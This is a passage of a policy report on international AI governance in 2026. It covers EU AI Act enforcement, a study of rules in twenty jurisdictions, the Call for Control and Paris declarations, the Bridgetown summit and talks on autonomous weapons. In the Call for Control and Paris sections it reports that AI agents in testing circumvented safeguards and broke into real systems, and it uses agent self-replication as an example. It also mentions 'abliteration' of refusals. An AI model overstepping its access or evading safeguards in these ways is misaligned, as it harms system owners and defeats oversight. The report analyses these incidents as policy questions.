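The duty to report such events is also uncertain, because it depends on what counts as a "serious incident". LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report an incident involving the software service RubyGems, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about another in Australia. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this, and recommends interpreting the duty according to its purpose of keeping regulators informed. The investigations could therefore matter more for how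 the Commission interprets the law than for any fine.

### Leicht's case against regulating from abroad

Anton Leicht thinks middle powers should largely stop trying to regulate how foreign companies develop AI. In January 2026, before the EU's enforcement powers began, he argued in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that such regulation no longer works and has started to backfire.

He accepts that the Code's safety chapter implements the Act well, but worries that when a rule becomes expensive for a frontier developer, the developer can ask the American government to intervene. In his view, the GDPR succeeded partly because officials worked out its details before most politicians were paying attention, and companies had built their compliance systems by the time opposition grew. AI is now too prominent for that to happen again, and Washington watches closely for foreign rules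 that affect American companies.

Leicht argues that campaigns to constrain the United States through foreign laws harm the cause of AI safety itself. American advocates of safety rules have to defend themselves against the charge of importing "European-style" regulation. Campaigners who announce this aim also make Americans more hostile to treaties that might have quietly had the same effect. In middle powers, he argues, these campaigners ask governments to use scarce leverage for the benefit of the whole world, and so lose influence over national policy. He would rather they helped their countries cope with job losses and prepare for misuse, for example by investing in defensive technology.

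There is some evidence of the pressure Leicht describes. World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* reports that the Commission proposed the delay to the AI Act after large technology companies objected, and that the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked tariff relief to changes in EU digital rules. But another American official attributed "90 percent of issues" in cooperation on AI to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, so the AI Act may be less of an irritant than Leicht suggests. The EU also kept to its timetable for powers over general-purpose models. If it now investigates two of the leading American developers and Washington forces it to stop, Leicht's argument will be much stronger. A completed investigation that changed how the companies contain their agents would be good evidence against it.

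Leicht's argument also applies less to most middle powers than to the EU. Schwab and colleagues found that these countries have mostly regulated the use of AI in banks, courts, public offices and online platforms, which is roughly what Leicht recommends.

### South Korea's Framework Act

South Korea is the only country in the study that has written its own binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. Its Framework Act of 2025 and Enforcement Decree of January 2026 require these developers to assess and manage risks. The duties can also apply to companies that deploy models built by others.

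South Korea's rules cover fewer models than the EU's. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, though its developer can try to rebut this. South Korea's compute threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a test of how severe its effects could be. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but fall below South Korea's threshold. Even a model trained with 2 × 10^26 might stop meeting the Korean criteria once newer models overtook it.

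The two laws also focus on different dangers. The Korean Act refers to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, but does not specifically name weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. It has no channel for reporting serious incidents, though separate voluntary guidelines include a reporting procedure for financial companies. When Schwab and colleagues finished their study, the government was consulting on further rules for operators above the compute threshold, which may fill part of this gap.

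### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions to find out how far such laws agree. The nineteen are Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland in Europe; India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in Asia; Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa; Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru in the Americas; and Australia. The team chose them for regional variety and for the languages it could read. The sample is not random, so its percentages do not describe middle powers in general.

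Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for statutes, guidance, strategies and bills. They included a text if it defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or if it dealt with risks specific to such systems. They then extracted every provision on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting or monitoring harm, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they recorded its legal force, whom it bound and what it covered. If a completed search found nothing in one of these areas, they recorded that as a finding.

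This produced 382 provisions in 101 documents and 205 confirmed absences. Anthropic's Claude helped extract most of the records, and a researcher checked each of these against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction, in interviews for Canada, Chile and Japan and in writing for the others.

Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions have none of their own. France and Germany are among the ten because the researchers counted EU law separately, although it binds both countries. Britain's 12 binding provisions are all in laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a Brussels research centre whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, similarly concludes that middle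 powers prefer soft law.

The gap between how many provisions exist and how many are binding is widest for evaluation. Sixteen jurisdictions have a total of 136 provisions on testing AI, but only six are binding. Just two require the company that built a model to evaluate it, one in the EU and one in South Korea.

These counts give a provision that affects one court system the same weight as one that affects every frontier developer. The study records what documents require, not what companies do, so it can miss guidance that people treat as binding, as in Japan. Its categories also come partly from the EU Act, so it is less surprising that the EU covers them best. To check for distortion, the researchers removed twelve documents that only define generative AI, and the main patterns remained.

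### What the prohibitions cover

Of the 127 prohibitions in the sample, 90 concern uses of AI, 24 concern capabilities and 13 concern outcomes. About half of the use-based prohibitions are binding, compared with a fifth of the capability-based ones. None takes effect at a defined level of capability.

Most of the prohibitions concern manipulation, children's safety and human rights. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capability. Schwab and colleagues attribute this to the laws governments already had. Making sexual images of children was a crime before AI could produce them, so legislatures only had to extend the offence. No comparable law covered what a developer's model must be unable to do.

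Even without these bans, a person who breaks into a bank with an AI agent can still commit an ordinary computer crime. The study generally leaves out such laws, which apply regardless of technology. It also excludes defence and national security, where governments may have unpublished rules. Civilian AI law lacks a limit on the company that builds the hacking agent. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) doubts that middle powers could avert a cyber crisis by regulating in advance, and recommends that they coordinate and share information.

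Many of the existing prohibitions would also be hard to enforce, because 56 per cent specify no way to detect a breach. Among the rest, more than half rely on the regulated organisation to monitor itself, and only 14 per cent name someone else. Absolute bans, the closest equivalent to a red line, are worse, with 27 of the 39 having no detection mechanism. Many are in criminal laws or ethics charters, which depend on complaints, police work or bad publicity. Conditional bans more often belong to regulatory systems that already have inspectors.

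### Four ways to forbid loss of control

Jurisdictions that address the same danger may still prohibit different things. Schwab and colleagues found four approaches to loss of control that share no common threshold or trigger.

| Jurisdiction | Document | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | AI ethics principles | AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive people | Advisory |
| New South Wales, Australia | AI Assessment Framework | Limits on self-replication and real-time kill switches | Mandatory for state agencies |
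| India | AI Governance Guidelines | A human must approve critical autonomous actions | Advisory |
| European Union | Code of Practice | Developers must not proceed if the risk is unacceptable | Voluntary |

Suppose an agent copies itself to a rented server without permission but does no further damage. In the Emirates, this would break the rule only if the agent had deceived someone. An agency in New South Wales would have to ask whether the agent had exceeded its limits on replication and whether staff could still shut it down. Under the Indian guidelines, the answer would depend on whether renting a server was a "critical" action. In Europe, the test would be whether the developer had judged the risk acceptable before going ahead. All four governments could say that they oppose loss of control and still disagree about whether anyone had done anything wrong.

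Differences in legal style add to the problem. In the EU and Brazil, most prohibitions state what people "shall not" do. Japan and Taiwan more often list precautions that people "must" take, and someone who takes them has complied even if the harm occurs. Australia, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates mostly use "should". A treaty written as an absolute ban would need considerable redrafting to fit all of these systems.

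Middle powers agree fairly widely on which topics AI rules should cover, but much less on whether to make the rules binding, and they have the fewest shared prohibitions where the harm would be gravest. Negotiators could draw on plenty of national law for child safety and some for surveillance, but for engineered pathogens they would do better to start with duties to assess risk. Eleven provisions in the sample, including some from Singapore, Taiwan and the EU, call for assessing the risk of AI-assisted chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, compared with a single prohibition. But only two documents, the EU's Code and a British testing plan, include tests of how much a model adds to what a person could already do. A capability-based ban would depend on that measurement, and governments have not agreed how much added help should trigger one.

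## What have governments agreed about frontier AI?

Many governments now agree that developers should test frontier models, let independent experts evaluate them and report serious incidents, but they have not jointly banned developers from building or releasing anything. The agreements come from a series of summits that began in 2023, one treaty, and several declarations between September and November 2026.

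### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in signing a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the danger together but set no limits.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement promising to identify risk thresholds. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. China took part in Seoul but did not sign.

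The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no such thresholds. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain declined to sign. The British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little to address national security.

Almost 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed the declaration that followed the New Delhi summit in February 2026, about three times as many as at the first summit, at Bletchley. The declaration's commitments were voluntary and dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI, as the summits had moved away from the dangers that prompted the first one. Seoul was the only summit where governments pledged to define thresholds, and they let that work lapse within a year.

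### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only agreement here that can create legal duties. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the European Union, Britain, Israel and the United States signed on the first day. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The treaty binds only states that ratify it, and it takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members.

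The convention is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has no special rules for frontier models. Parties must ensure that public authorities respect these principles when they use AI. For private companies, a party can either apply the convention's obligations or take other measures to the same end.

The convention requires each party to assess whether some uses of AI are so incompatible with human rights that they need a moratorium or a ban, but it does not list any forbidden uses itself. Two parties could carry out this duty conscientiously and reach opposite conclusions about face recognition, for example, so the convention does not establish shared red lines.

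It also leaves out national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security. It excludes research on systems not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception might apply if an agent broke into a hospital's records during a test.

### The Call for Control

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into real systems during testing. These incidents gave governments a concrete reason to return to the question of control. On 21 September, the leaders of Norway and Finland issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They named no company but wrote that AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems".

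Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 states signed at first, along with the president of the European Commission. Eleven of the states were European: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain. The others were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, 21 states had signed, but Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not. By 20 November, the number had risen to 32, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

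The leaders made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
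- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The first request calls for "mandatory" testing, but the leaders addressed it to companies and did not specify who would compel them. A company can abandon a test it imposes on itself, just as Anthropic abandoned its implied promise to pause. Governments could require testing by law, but of the signatories Schwab and colleagues studied, only those in the European Union had done so.

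Testing before deployment would not have prevented the July incidents either, because the agents did the damage during tests. More testing could lead to more such accidents unless developers also contain the agents better. The leaders did not specifically request better containment.

The third request is the most ambitious, and the closest any of these governments have come to a shared threshold. But crossing this threshold would only trigger a meeting, whereas crossing a red line would require the developer to stop. For example, if evaluators found that a new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, governments would meet under the Call for Control to discuss the model, but the developer could carry on unless national law prevented it.

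Such an institution could still be useful because its members would have to agree in advance on what to measure and where to set the threshold, which is the hardest part of drafting a capability-based prohibition. They could later attach a stronger consequence to the same threshold. So far, the signatories have only asked UN members to explore the idea.

### The Paris declaration

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and AI companies together to sign the same text. About 50 people took part, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and many joined by video.

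The list of signatories has changed several times. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but leaves out one of the companies, Sakana AI. The text remained open to other signatories, and on 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

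France, Britain and Japan joined this declaration after staying out of the Call for Control in September. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting, but Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

The signatories made three main commitments: to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, particularly cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control; to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format; and to create a public repository for those results. This reporting resembles the standard summary that Christoph wants from the EU's AI Office.

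In the second commitment, on responsibility, developers promise to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, and to install mechanisms for shutting models down, "including during training and internal use". The shutdown promise addresses the July incidents more directly than the Call for Control did, because it covers a model before anyone outside the company can use it. Governments recognise that the law should settle who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

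The third commitment is to share information and give early warning of serious incidents. Governments also promise confidential channels for employees to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. These channels may prove one of the more valuable promises, because an employee who sees a test agent escape will know long before a foreign regulator does.

Much of the wording gives the signatories room to do less. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could decide that an evaluation was not appropriate and still comply. Signatories also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards, but only those that national authorities have established or recognised, so the promise adds nothing in a country without such standards. On reporting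 incidents, they only see value in exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation "would help, and what its scope could be".

The section on open-weight models is similarly cautious. Developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", in which someone edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. But they don't promise to withhold models that are vulnerable to it, and they stress the benefits of open-weight development. Mistral and Hugging Face would have found stronger wording hard to accept, since open models are central to their business.

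The official versions differ on whether they mention verification. In the Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian text has the same sentence without "verification". This may be only a drafting error, since the commitments are the same in every version. None of those commitments sets up a way to verify that signatories comply.

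The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which helped to launch the Global Call, complained that the declaration is too weak, and the text does lack penalties, deadlines and a shared limit on risk. However, two leading frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the declaration, and neither signed the Call for Control. If either company now lost control of an agent in training and had no means of shutting it down, critics could point to a specific public promise that the company had broken.

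### The United Nations and Bridgetown

The UN has many more members than any of these groups, but its new AI bodies cannot set rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 expert members, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and other participants. The panel assesses evidence but does not prescribe policy. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI.

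The Dialogue first met in July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI. These governments could hardly have influenced earlier agreements, so the Dialogue made the debate more representative, though it could not bind anyone. Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, argues that the roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists. That is plausible for testing and incident reports, which all the recent declarations recommend, but much less plausible for deciding when a developer has to stop.

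The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, two days after the Call for Control, and the Paris signatories later cited the meeting as part of the groundwork for cooperation. Unlike the other UN bodies, the Council can impose obligations on every member state when it finds a threat to international peace. But the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so it could not impose a red line on either against its will.

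On 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked member states "to develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). According to allAfrica, he wants it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and support for countries that need help applying it.

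Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, had said three days earlier that countries would use the framework to build their own safety institutions, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation. Governments could adopt a set of principles without ratifying anything, which makes the one-year target more realistic, but even complete success would leave them without a binding prohibition. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to do the work.

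The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes it as an appeal to governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome, and military uses were not on the agenda. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Call for Control. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

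### Measured against the end of 2026

The table compares the convention with the texts and proposals from late 2026. The totals for the two declarations are the latest figures officials gave in November.

| Text | Signatories | Legal force | Prohibition | Thresholds | Checking | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Include the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan | Binding on states that ratify it, once in force | None shared; each party considers bans | None | National oversight and reports to the other parties | None for bans |
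| Call for Control, September 2026 | 32 states and the European Commission | None | None | Would trigger a meeting; no levels set | Independent evaluators; possibly a new institution | None |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | 18 heads of state and government, 11 AI leaders | None | None | None | Independent evaluators "where appropriate" | None |
| Bridgetown Call to Action, November 2026 | Issued by the summit without negotiation | None | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
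| Guterres's proposed framework | None yet; open to all UN members | None intended | None proposed | None proposed | Independent oversight, not yet designed | November 2027 |

Gizmodo's *AI experts urgently call on governments to think about maybe doing something* reports that the organisers of the Global Call wanted any agreement to be based on a clear list of prohibitions, "robust, auditable verification mechanisms" and an independent body to oversee it. Governments have no such list, and verification and an independent body are so far only ideas that the signatories of the Call for Control want to explore. Governments will almost certainly not reach such an agreement by the campaign's deadline at the end of 2026, which is less than four weeks away.

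A defender of the governments could reply that testing has to come first, because a ban on models that help people make pathogens requires a way to measure that help. Shared methods and comparable results would make it much easier to negotiate a threshold later. On this view, the governments had made a reasonable start by autumn 2026, even though campaigners had hoped for a finished agreement.

This is persuasive for bans on AI capabilities, but bans on particular uses don't depend on such measurements. The Paris signatories could have condemned the use of AI to make sexual images of children, which many countries already treat as a crime, without waiting for any new test. Such a clause would have required little of them and set a precedent for including prohibitions in joint texts on AI. Its absence suggests that they were more interested in cooperating on safety than in drawing red lines.

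No government signed the Global Call, but 32 states had by November 2026 backed at least the study of an international institution concerned with verification and capability thresholds. Whether any of them drafts a proposal for such an institution is a better measure of progress than how many more states sign.

### Missing regions and the price of support

The first 20 signatories of the Call for Control included no states from Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia or East Asia. Kenya and South Africa were the only ones from sub-Saharan Africa, and Singapore was the only one from Southeast Asia. The nine states on the Dutch list for the Paris declaration added Japan and Sierra Leone, but no states from Latin America or South Asia. Later signatories may have filled some of these gaps.

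Brazil and India were absent from both early lists, which matters more than the number of countries missing. Both have very large markets, so developers would find it harder to avoid a rule that included them. India hosted the New Delhi summit and could speak for countries that are more worried about being left behind than about losing control of AI.

Those countries are asking for the means to use and test AI. Gill said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A government without such a team may not notice that an AI agent has entered its tax records, let alone report it under a shared alert system. The day before the Bridgetown summit, the UN's scientific panel recommended in a brief that countries test models in their own languages to find where the models fail or become unsafe. Models still perform far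 worse in many African languages and Caribbean creoles.

Participants at Bridgetown proposed regional pools of the processors that run AI models, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. The Bahamas' innovation minister, Sebastian Bastian, wants small island states included from the outset, and warned that access to advanced technology means little without the capacity to use it (The Tribune, *Bastian*, 2026). In November, the Bahamian prime minister, Philip Davis, asked Commonwealth leaders to protect their digital sovereignty and share technology (The Tribune, *PM Davis*, 2026).

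Rich countries could meet these requests to win support for a red line, and some of the spending would also help to enforce it. If only a few wealthy states can test a model, the rest have to take their word that it has crossed a threshold, which governments are unlikely to do if they suspect that talk of danger is an excuse to exclude them. Regional laboratories with their own staff and computers could check the result for their governments by repeating the test. But the Bridgetown text only urges others to invest, and a poor country would be unwise to give up a negotiating position for money that nobody has promised.

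Besides asking for investment, Mottley agreed that a frontier developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the model in an emergency. She wanted this to be "a condition of the sale". The French AI and Digital Council had worried about Americans controlling such a switch. Mottley wants the customer to have one too. Barbados could use it to stop a company from serving its residents, but not to stop an agent running on a server in another country. For that it would need the shutdown mechanisms that developers promised in Paris, and someone able to make the developers use them.

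The next opportunity for a wider agreement may be the G20, the group of leading economies that includes the United States, China, India and Brazil. Britain will chair it in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the presidency. After the Paris meeting, Britain planned to take international AI standards to the group, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Both leading AI powers would take part, but the G20 works by consensus, so either could block a prohibition. Barbados and most of the other countries that first joined the debate in 2026 have no seat of their own.

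## Are states closer to red lines on military AI?

Most civilian AI laws and declarations leave out the armed forces, so governments have negotiated separately about military AI. They have focused on two possible red lines. One would forbid weapons that select and attack people without meaningful human control, and the other would forbid letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons. Large majorities at the United Nations have voted for resolutions supporting human control in both cases. But no treaty requires it, and much of the opposition comes from states that have or are developing these weapons.

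### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention, according to the UN guidance cited in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A person still activates the weapon and may choose the area and the type of target, but does not choose which object or person it hits. Some armies have had such weapons for decades. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, circles over an area and dives at any enemy radar it detects.

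Many governments want a "two-tier" treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The rules for permitted weapons might limit their targets, search area and operating time, and require that a person be able to switch them off.

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons disagree about which ones it should cover. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, would ban all autonomous weapons that target people, along with any whose effects their users cannot adequately predict. A narrower ban would cover only weapons that no army could use lawfully. For example, the ICRC would ban a drone that finds enemy soldiers with a camera and kills them without human approval. Under the narrower ban, an army could keep the drone if it reliably distinguished its targets from civilians and from wounded or surrendering soldiers. Military powers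 could accept the narrower ban more easily because the laws of war already forbid weapons that cannot make such distinctions.

Neither version would cover software that only recommends targets, because a person still approves each attack. But an officer with a few seconds to check each recommendation may approve nearly all of them, which is hardly meaningful human control. Negotiators would therefore also have to decide how much time and information the officer needs.

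### From Geneva to New York

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on particular weapons. The parties meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They last banned a type of weapon in 1995, when they prohibited blinding lasers.

Supporters of a treaty therefore turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote and includes the many states that have not joined the CCW. Its resolutions do not bind governments, but it can start negotiations or adopt a treaty for states to sign. In 2013 it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus.

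The UN General Assembly has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on each resolution some weeks before the full Assembly does.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | 152 for, 4 against, 11 abstaining |
| 2024 | 161 for, 3 against, 13 abstaining | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstaining |
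| 2025 | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining |

United Nations records show that Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted no in the 2023 committee vote. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates abstained.

Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots: UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists the states that withheld support in the full Assembly a year later. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Six of the fifteen abstaining states were in eastern Europe (Ukraine, Poland, Romania, Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia) and five in the Middle East (Israel, Turkey, Iran, Syria and Saudi Arabia). The others were China, India, Nicaragua and Fiji.

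Support has remained high, at 163 states in October 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Small changes in these totals mean little, because some depend on which delegations vote that day. In 2024, for instance, the total rose from 161 in committee to 166 when five more states, including Botswana and Grenada, voted in favour.

The resolutions also required little of the states that voted for them. The 2024 resolution arranged talks in New York, the first open to all UN members, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The 2025 resolution urged the CCW to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations".

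Far fewer governments have supported specific steps towards a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count from November 2026. JURIST says this count includes states that are only open to negotiating an instrument. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that 50 states had called for a strict negotiating mandate in October. Under their plan, a group of experts would have met for 25 days in 2027 and produced a draft protocol that year. Ireland led the 50 states, which included Brazil, France, Germany, Italy and Mexico. Britain did not join.

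### A treaty by 2026

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC called for new international law on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots reported that Guterres wanted states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument".

A month later, the CCW parties told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group could therefore draft provisions but not decide whether they would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes how the Netherlands, which chaired the group, revised a "rolling text" from one session to the next. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered this text a good enough basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries did.

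On 5 September 2026, the experts agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). This was progress, since states cannot ban or regulate a weapon until they agree on what it is. But Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, considers the experts' report heavily watered down. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), he also describes how the CCW's Review Conference weakened the next mandate that November.

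Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference open negotiations on a binding treaty. Russia delayed the start on Monday 16 November by blocking the agenda. That week, a clear majority still supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. But by Thursday evening, all the proposal's operative parts were in square brackets, which mark wording that delegations have not accepted.

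On Friday someone proposed a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. Supporters of a treaty then offered an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" but no longer included a promise of a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to both. An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone.

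The experts now have until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whereas the 2023 mandate covered only the elements of one. They still don't know what legal force it will have, because states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Any of the 128 parties can still prevent agreement at the end.

The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, acknowledged that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal this year. States have missed his target by at least two years and have not begun formal treaty negotiations.

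Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. JURIST reports that the Americans preferred voluntary norms, while the Russians argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. But in Løvold's account of the last night, Russia made the decisive objections. Under the consensus rule, a state that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet while another blocks it, so we cannot tell whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock text.

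Løvold concludes that governments serious about rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. The General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote, or willing states could negotiate among themselves, as they did to ban landmines and cluster munitions. Either route would avoid the Russian veto but would not oblige Russia to comply.

### Voluntary commitments

The Netherlands and South Korea tried a different approach in 2023, when they started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At these summits, governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss voluntary measures, such as testing weapons and training the people who use them.

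More than 60 states endorsed the outcomes of the summits in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. The United States endorsed both, but China endorsed only the first. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending signed the final declaration. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine were among those that signed, but the United States and China did not. The declaration, *Pathways to Action*, supports legal compliance and continued human involvement but is not binding, so fear of legal obligations probably does not explain the low number of signatures.

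The United States also launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, which more than 50 states have endorsed. These states promise to conduct legal reviews, test systems for their intended uses, have senior officials oversee the most consequential systems, and be able to deactivate any that behave unexpectedly. These standards could prevent accidents, but the declaration doesn't draw a red line because it doesn't ban any type of weapon. Austria, which leads the campaign for a treaty, and Israel, which opposes a timetable for one, were both able to endorse it.

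American support for even this kind of cooperation has since weakened. In 2024 the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea. In 2025 it voted against a similar resolution, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American objection that the 2025 resolution "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. Yet the resolution's main practical step was a three-day exchange of views. The United States did not attend that meeting, held in Geneva in June 2026, according to Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

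### Ariga's supply-chain strategy

Umi Ariga of the Japan Institute of International Affairs thinks middle powers can do more through military supply chains than through declarations. In *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (March 2026), Ariga contrasts governments that want to field AI before their rivals do with governments that want safeguards first. The two groups measure success differently and meet in different places, so they rarely have to answer each other.

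Ariga's main example of the faster approach is the US Department of War's 2026 AI strategy, which directs the armed forces to deploy frontier models within 30 days of their public release and treats moving too slowly as riskier than "imperfect alignment". Allies that want their forces to work with American ones have to keep up, and may then depend on American software that has not passed the legal reviews and tests they publicly support. Ariga compares this with the F-35 fighter, which allied air forces cannot keep combat-ready without American software and data.

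But the United States also needs its allies' chips, equipment and minerals. It leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chains for AI and semiconductors. South Korea and the Netherlands participate in both Pax Silica and REAIM, so Ariga thinks they are well placed to connect the two. They could press for shared standards on testing, documentation and incident reports, and allow only companies that meet those standards to compete for contracts or use shared computing. Members could also agree on how to protect and trace military data, train operators together and encourage AI companies to adopt common safeguards.

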